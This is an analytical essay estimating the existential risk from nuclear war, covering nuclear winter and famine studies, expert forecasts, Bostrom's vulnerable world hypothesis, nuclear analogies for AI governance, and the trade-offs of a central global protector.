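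The war in Ukraine shows how far people can differ over the risk in a particular year. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the danger before the war to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during it to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is an increase from about 1% a year to 17%. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, professional forecasters gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, and thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. The absence of a nuclear war in the three years after Hellman wrote does little to settle the disagreement, because even at 17% a year there was a 58% chance of that outcome.

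Changes in arsenals, rivalries and treaties could all affect the rate, and not always in the expected direction. The deep cuts of the 1990s reduced the number of people a war could kill, but may have done less to reduce the chance of one. China's build-up adds a third large arsenal and two more pairs of major rivals. Without inspections under New START, Washington and Moscow have less reliable information about each other.

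The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and said an invasion would lead them to slightly more than double their forecast of nuclear catastrophe. Deadly fighting between Russia and the United States, which they thought only 5% likely, would triple it. If the experts' rate stayed constant, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over the next hundred years would be 22%. If the rate held until the mid-2040s and then doubled, the chance would be about 36%, and if it halved then instead, about 14%.

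The same experts thought governments could reduce the risk by that much. The median expert expected six policies together to halve it by 2045. The two most popular were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and a review by each state of how its own weapons might go off by accident or mistake. The median expert gave each of these two a 15% chance of adoption.

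## How much of that chance threatens humanity's survival

A war can kill 10 million people without ending civilization for good, so the chance of an existential catastrophe depends on two factors:

chance of existential catastrophe per century = chance of nuclear war per century × chance that such a war is existential

The chance of a nuclear war and the fraction of such wars that would be existential must refer to the same kind of war. If a nuclear catastrophe has a 15% chance per century and one in a hundred would be existential, the existential risk is 0.15% per century. An estimate that starts from a 45% chance of a nuclear war of any size has to use one in three hundred, because the additional wars are less deadly. Using one in a hundred would wrongly triple the result.

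The second factor depends mostly on what happens after the bombing. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives rough estimates of the deaths from each cause. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many as the explosions.

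### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Nuclear winter* is a cooling of the world's climate caused by smoke from burning cities. Scientists recognized the possibility in the early 1980s. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, breaks the process into steps.

The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away. The blast wave that follows may blow out some flames, but it also wrecks buildings and starts new fires. If there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

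The soot then has to reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Lower down, rain removes most of it within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher. Scientists saw this after the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, when smoke rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But each of those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the mildest scenario in the best-known famine study involves 5 million tonnes.

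With less sunlight, the land starts to cool within weeks, and temperatures reach their lowest point two or three years after the war. Rainfall also drops. Crops ripen late or die of cold before harvest.

### How many people might starve

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues published that famine study in 2022. They ran six scenarios through models of climate, crops and fisheries, five for a war between India and Pakistan and one for a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. Four of the six show the range:

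| War | Warheads, all on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| US–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

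In the mildest case, the main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the worst case, they yield about 90% fewer at the lowest point. Fishing could not make up the difference, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

Countries that took no part in a war could lose more of their food than those that fought it. In a scenario where a war in South Asia produces 27 million tonnes of soot, calorie production falls by 30 to 86% in China, Russia, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea. In India and Pakistan, which are warmer, the cooling reduces production by less than 10%, though the bombing would do further damage.

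The last column of the table depends heavily on what people do. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade stops and that countries give people only half the grain they now feed to animals. If people instead ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, everyone would have enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, cites later research which found that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. Farmers could move hardy crops to warmer regions, and factories could grow edible protein from microbes. Jehn wrote with help from ALLFED, an organization that promotes such foods. He acknowledges that trade might not continue. Export bans spread during the rice crisis of 2007–08, when the shortage was tiny by comparison.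 Some ports might also freeze, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), an account of a meeting held by an international association of scientists.

### The dispute over soot

Jon Reisner's team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory expects much less soot to form and spread than Xia's team does, and therefore a milder effect on the climate. Jehn reports that outsiders cannot check the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code are not easily available. Critics say the group around Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, makes overly pessimistic assumptions. Many of the alarming studies also rely on the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

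Both sides may be biased. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and several nuclear winter researchers have campaigned for arms control. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament noticed the campaigning but could not tell whether it had shaped the research or resulted from it.

Estimates can differ this widely because the amount of soot is a product of several uncertain numbers. Researchers must estimate how much fuel a city contains, how much of it burns, how much of that becomes soot, how much soot rises high enough, and how much escapes the rain on the way up. If two teams differ by a factor of two at each of these five steps, always in the same direction, their totals differ by a factor of 32. If the higher total is 150 million tonnes, the lower is less than 5 million, below the mildest of Xia's scenarios. Estimates of the flammability of modern cities alone range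 from values that would make nuclear winter impossible to values that would guarantee it. The great urban fires of the past may be poor guides because building materials and safety standards have changed.

The National Academies left the dispute unresolved. Their committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll, and its remit excluded fallout. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand fires, emissions and human reactions much less well, and that the errors compound from one step to the next. It suggested scenarios for others to model. The largest has 2,000 warheads and assumes that each country fires half its stockpile and keeps the rest to deter others.

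Xia's worst case uses more than 4,000 warheads, which is more than all nine nuclear states now have deployed. It also assumes that every one is aimed at a city, whereas the committee wants modellers to include other targets. So 150 million tonnes of soot is probably close to the upper limit for present arsenals, though even 2,000 warheads could burn a great many cities.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to assess the effects of nuclear war, and it will report in 2027 (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). Ana María Cetto, who chairs the panel, told diplomats that the last such UN study dated from 1988 (*Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). The panel has separate groups for physical effects, direct harm to people and farming, and wider economic and political damage. Its work was still under way in November 2026, according to Pugwash's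 *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

### Extinction and failure to recover

Even in the worst of Xia's scenarios, about a billion people survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1800. The model has a population of 6.7 billion, of whom 360 million die directly and 5.3 billion die of hunger. Australia does best, because its wheat harvest changes little or even improves.

Humanity would die out only if something also killed almost all of these people, including those on remote islands that nobody had a reason to bomb. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Toon compares nuclear war to the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which wiped out about three-quarters of known species, but he describes the impact as a more extreme shock.

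Permanent collapse is harder to rule out. The survivors might have no electricity grid, fertilizer industry or imported medicines. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a "limited" exchange could bring down linked systems for food, water, power and trade. But a collapse is existential only if nobody ever rebuilds. A population of ten million growing by 1% a year would reach a billion in under five centuries. The survivors and their descendants would have books, tools and plenty of scrap metal, though less coal and oil within easy reach than the first industrial societies had. Industry has never been lost everywhere at once, so there is little evidence about how hard it would be to rebuild.

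A war could also do lasting harm by making other disasters more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expect a war to severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. A government might release secret biological weapons, for example, or the destruction of several great powers might leave one dictatorship in charge of the rest. Some people who doubt that nuclear war could kill everyone think these indirect routes account for most of the existential danger. Their case is plausible, but researchers have done very little work on how likely any of the routes is.

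### Published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. The estimate is his own judgement, and his definition of existential catastrophe is broad enough to include a permanent world tyranny. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is between 5% and 25% per century, his figure implies that between 0.4% and 2% of such catastrophes would be existential.

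The 2022 tournament asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100:

| Group | A tenth of humanity dies | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 left | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |

The experts' median estimate is twice the superforecasters' for the smaller disaster but seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Only 13 nuclear experts answered, so another panel could easily have given a different figure.

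The superforecasters' answers for earlier dates show that they did not think present arsenals were very likely to cause extinction. For the period up to 2030, they gave a 0.5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity and a 0.001% chance of extinction, a ratio of one in 500. For 2050 to 2100, the ratio is about one in 34. They may have been allowing for bigger arsenals, since they expected more warheads and more nuclear states than the experts did. But people are bad at telling very small probabilities apart, so the pattern may mean little.

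News reports can make the danger sound better established than it is. In October 2026 a commission of 37 experts convened by The Lancet, a medical journal, put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of a list of 17 threats to health. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that either threat could end humanity "as we know it", a much weaker claim than the headline. Dockrill (2026) uses the phrase "extinction potential" in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, but neither phrase gives a probability.

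Some analysts think even Ord's figure is far too high. One calculation puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year. It assumes that a severe food shortage would have a one in a million chance of killing everyone, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That is weak evidence about the risk from a famine, since a species' average lifespan covers mostly ordinary times.

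Any estimate that low also has to allow for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure of a model in which one nuclear catastrophe in a million is existential, and gives a 1% chance to a second model in which one in ten is existential. The combined chance that a nuclear catastrophe is existential is about 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the second model. A sceptic can fairly ask what evidence justifies giving that model even 1%.

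### Combining the two factors

The chance of nuclear war can be high while the chance of extinction is low, because much else has to go wrong after a war starts. Suppose, using invented figures, that one nuclear catastrophe in three is an all-out war between the largest powers, that one in three of those wars causes a severe nuclear winter, and that humanity never recovers from one in twenty of those winters. One nuclear catastrophe in 180 would then be existential. With a 15% chance of a nuclear catastrophe per century, the existential risk would be about 0.08% per century, close to Ord's figure.

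Other inputs give very different answers:

| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe per century | Chance that it is existential | Existential risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |
| 15% | 1% | 0.15%, or about 1 in 670 |
| 25% | 5% | 1.25%, or 1 in 80 |

The last result is 250 times the first. The chance of war varies by a factor of five and the chance that the war is existential varies by a factor of fifty, so better research on fires, food and recovery would narrow the range more than better forecasts of war. A chance of about 0.2% to 2% that the war is existential seems most reasonable. Much higher values are hard to reconcile with a billion survivors in the worst famine scenario, and much lower ones require more confidence about soot and recovery than the evidence supports. Combined with a 5% to 25% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, that range gives an existential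 risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.5% per century.

The case for preventing nuclear war holds even without the risk of extinction. If there is a 15% chance per century of a war that kills 100 million people, the expected toll is 15 million deaths. A 0.1% chance of losing all of the roughly 8 billion people living today has an expected toll of about 8 million. The extinction risk has the larger expected toll only if we also count the people who would otherwise have been born later.

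## What the record says about other technologies and a central protector

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial effort. That difficulty is a fact of physics, so no government can take credit for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easier to make.

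### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In Bostrom's thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that a battery, a metal object and some glass are enough to cause a nuclear explosion. He wants other physicists to stop publishing, but he can't persuade them without telling them the secret. If the US government closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Nobody could collect all the world's glass and metal. Before long, extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would be destroying cities. Bostrom describes a more hopeful version, in which governments respond with informants, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions, and a darker one, in which societies collapse into nuclear civil wars.

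Bostrom generalizes this into the hypothesis that, at some level of technology, civilization is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world has far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of humanity or more than halving world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

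Bostrom also uses the real Cold War as evidence. Both superpowers accepted the risk of annihilation. They could have removed much of the danger, and saved trillions of dollars, by giving up most of their weapons, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He thinks governments could fail in the same way with something worse. The history supports him on disarmament, since the deepest cuts came only after the rivalry ended. But the same governments avoided using the weapons they kept, whether through skill or luck.

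In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to a draft of Bostrom's paper. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or hacking. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend either. By one index, a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon offer about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worried that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy, and he wanted the unfamiliar dangers of stronger government to get as much attention as those of technology.

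The lack of a trend is good evidence against a gradual increase in danger but poor evidence against the kind of sudden discovery Bostrom describes. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a 1938 graph of the power of explosives. Hanson's complaint about balance is fairer, because Bostrom lists the drawbacks of surveillance and world government but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### Features that made nuclear weapons containable

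Six features of nuclear weapons helped governments to contain them. The other technologies that writers on this subject discuss most are engineered pathogens and advanced AI, which have fewer of these features:

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Nothing comparable | Advanced chips, for the newest models |
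| Large, visible plants | Reactors and enrichment plants | Ordinary-looking laboratories | Data centres for training, but not for copying a model |
| Few capable actors | Nine states | Possibly many small teams | A few developers, then many users |
| Attributable attacks | Usually | Often doubtful | Often doubtful |
| Survivable retaliation | Yes, chiefly from submarines | No use against people ready to die | Uncertain if one side gets far ahead |
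| No profit from use | Little to gain from an attack | Little to gain for most people | Large profits from releasing models |

If building a weapon requires nothing scarce, nonproliferation depends on people not wanting it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that not wanting the weapons was already the main reason only nine states have them. The lack of a scarce ingredient might therefore matter less than it seems, as long as only governments could build the weapon.

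Without large plants, rivals get little warning. A laboratory that makes viruses deadlier can look just like one that develops vaccines, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners meant to do, which is the problem Lilienthal's group identified in 1946. Bostrom suggests partial substitutes, such as checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine.

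The number of people able to cause mass destruction probably matters most. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so if they could, and that no punishment could deter them. At a rate of one in a million, if the leaders of the nine nuclear states were a random sample of humanity, the chance that they included at least one such person would be about 1 in 110,000. Among a million people able to make the weapon, the chance would be 63%. Leaders are not a random sample, but the difference between the two probabilities is so large that this hardly matters.

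The harm done by a single success matters just as much. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities would probably survive in such a world. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. The absence of nuclear terrorism since 1945 is weak evidence about pathogens, because terrorists have never had a weapon that was both so easy to make and so deadly.

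Poor attribution weakens deterrence, but even a small chance of being identified can still deter an attack. Suppose an attacker would lose 1,000 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the attack, and an identified attacker faces retaliation half the time. The attacker should then expect to lose more than it gains if the chance of identification is above 0.2%. Governments with a lot to lose might therefore hold back even if they would probably escape blame. A greater danger is that a frightened government might retaliate against the wrong country.

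Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" scenario to show what happens when neither side can count on being able to retaliate. In it, navies can easily track missile submarines and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond, so both sides have a strong reason to fire first. The Cold War may have come closer to this than the usual account of deterrence suggests. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. Peace lasted anyway, perhaps because Moscow did not know its submarines were being tracked so closely.

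Finally, nobody gets rich by firing nuclear weapons, so on an ordinary day a government loses nothing by not using them. Bostrom notes that the main attraction of a nuclear first strike is relief from the fear of being struck. AI developers, by contrast, make money by releasing their models, so they lose revenue every day they hold one back. Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone willing to take more risk.

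### The dispute over nuclear models for AI

Many people want to govern AI the way governments have tried to govern nuclear weapons. A candidate for UN secretary-general proposed doing so in September 2026 (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had governed global risks before and must now do so for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the chemical weapons treaty the strongest precedents for a binding AI treaty with inspections.

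Some critics reply that AI has no good equivalent of uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, but smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, and anyone can copy a trained model. The article adds that even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, though it allows that superintelligence might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage. An earlier article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts the comparison between chips and uranium, since the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power, but objects that AI has no clear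 line between civil and military programmes.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that chip controls might limit who can build the newest systems but could not permanently stop terrorists from using older ones. Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. If a dangerous ability cost $100 million at first and the price fell tenfold each year, it would cost $1,000 after five years. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone whose land was large enough to hold sufficient traces in its soil. She would use the delay before such abilities become cheap to prepare defences, such as disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment, but admits that very fast progress might leave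 too little time.

Inspection would be difficult even for the newest AI systems. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Data centres are easy to see, and their operators could keep tamper-evident logs. But giving inspectors enough access to reassure one side can expose the other's secrets, and limiting access to protect those secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents can exploit. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three nuclear test inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspectors most.

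Daley thinks monitoring could suit both countries if neither expected a lasting lead, since a country that expected one would have little reason to agree. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a similar lesson, that the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviets saw it as preserving American dominance, while the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal Hatz describes, rivals would create a similar vulnerability by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful without being close. Scholars can learn from the failures, and ambitious proposals are easier to discuss because of the plans of 1946, although Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the 1946 plans are a single case.

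Others doubt that international treaties are the right place to start. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. One person can decide to release a model that people may later misuse to harm millions. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

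Toner's distinction settles much of this dispute. The nuclear record is relevant to the race to train the most advanced models, which involves a few rivals with expensive, visible facilities. It is a poor guide to what happens once those models' abilities become cheap, because the nuclear powers have never had to manage a bomb that anyone could copy.

### What a central protector would have to beat

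Bostrom thinks that only a global institution able to restrain any state, combined with surveillance able to stop any individual, could protect civilization against most such dangers. That would be a *central protector*, meaning a central authority that guards against every catastrophic technology. Whether it would be safer than rival states depends on three quantities:

- *D*, the existential risk per century under decentralized management;
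- *F*, the one-time existential risk of founding the protector;
- *K*, the risk per century that the protector later fails, for example through civil war or by missing a danger. A permanent world tyranny also counts here as an existential catastrophe.

Small risks roughly add up, so over *T* centuries the protector is safer if

*F* + *K* × *T* < *D* × *T*

For nuclear danger alone, a 20% chance of war per century and a 1% chance that such a war is existential make *D* 0.2%. To be worth founding for the sake of a single century, the protector's founding and failure risks must together be below 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If it lasts longer, it has more time to make up for a dangerous start:

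| Founding risk | Failure risk per century | Time until the protector is the safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 33 years |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 1 century |
| 1% | 0.05% | About 7 centuries |
| 1% | 0.15% | 20 centuries |
| Any | 0.2% or more | Never |

If a preventive war were as dangerous as the nuclear wars in the example, founding the protector by force would carry a 1% risk. Even if the protector never failed afterwards, it would take five centuries to remove as much risk as the war had added. Founding it by agreement would carry a risk of only 0.05% if the attempt had a 5% chance of leading to such a war. These figures leave out wars from which civilization recovers. Preventing those wars would be a further benefit of a protector, but founding it by force could cause one.

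The threshold is very uncertain. If *D* is 0.01%, at the low end of the plausible range, almost no protector could meet the threshold on nuclear danger alone, but at 0.5% it would be much easier to meet.

The case for a protector is much stronger if other technologies are more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. If he is right, a protector that removed a tenth of the risk from pandemics and AI would do more good than one that removed the entire nuclear risk. But his figures are personal judgements, and the nuclear record is least useful for checking them.

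Guarding against these dangers would also make the protector more dangerous. An authority concerned only with nuclear weapons could watch reactors, enrichment plants and stockpiles, but one that had to stop a small group from releasing a pathogen might have to watch everyone. Bostrom describes a system in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He accepts that a tyrant could take over such a system, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He thinks the risk might still be worth taking but does not reach an overall judgment.

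The nuclear record is evidence only about *D*. No world authority has ever functioned, so there are no data on how often one fails. A protector founded tomorrow would have to run for about 150,000 years without failing before its record alone could show, with 95% confidence, that *K* was below 0.2%. Eighty years without nuclear war cannot show that *D* is that low either, but researchers can at least study the parts of *D*, such as false alarms, crises and harvests.

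National governments are the nearest substitute for data on *K*, and many have fallen to coups, civil wars or dictators. They may mislead in both directions, because a world authority would have no foreign rivals to provoke its failure, but also none to help overthrow it if it became a tyranny.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky because, as Bostrom points out, international agreements can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. But rival states that wait can still create a protector later, whereas people who create a bad one may be unable to remove it.
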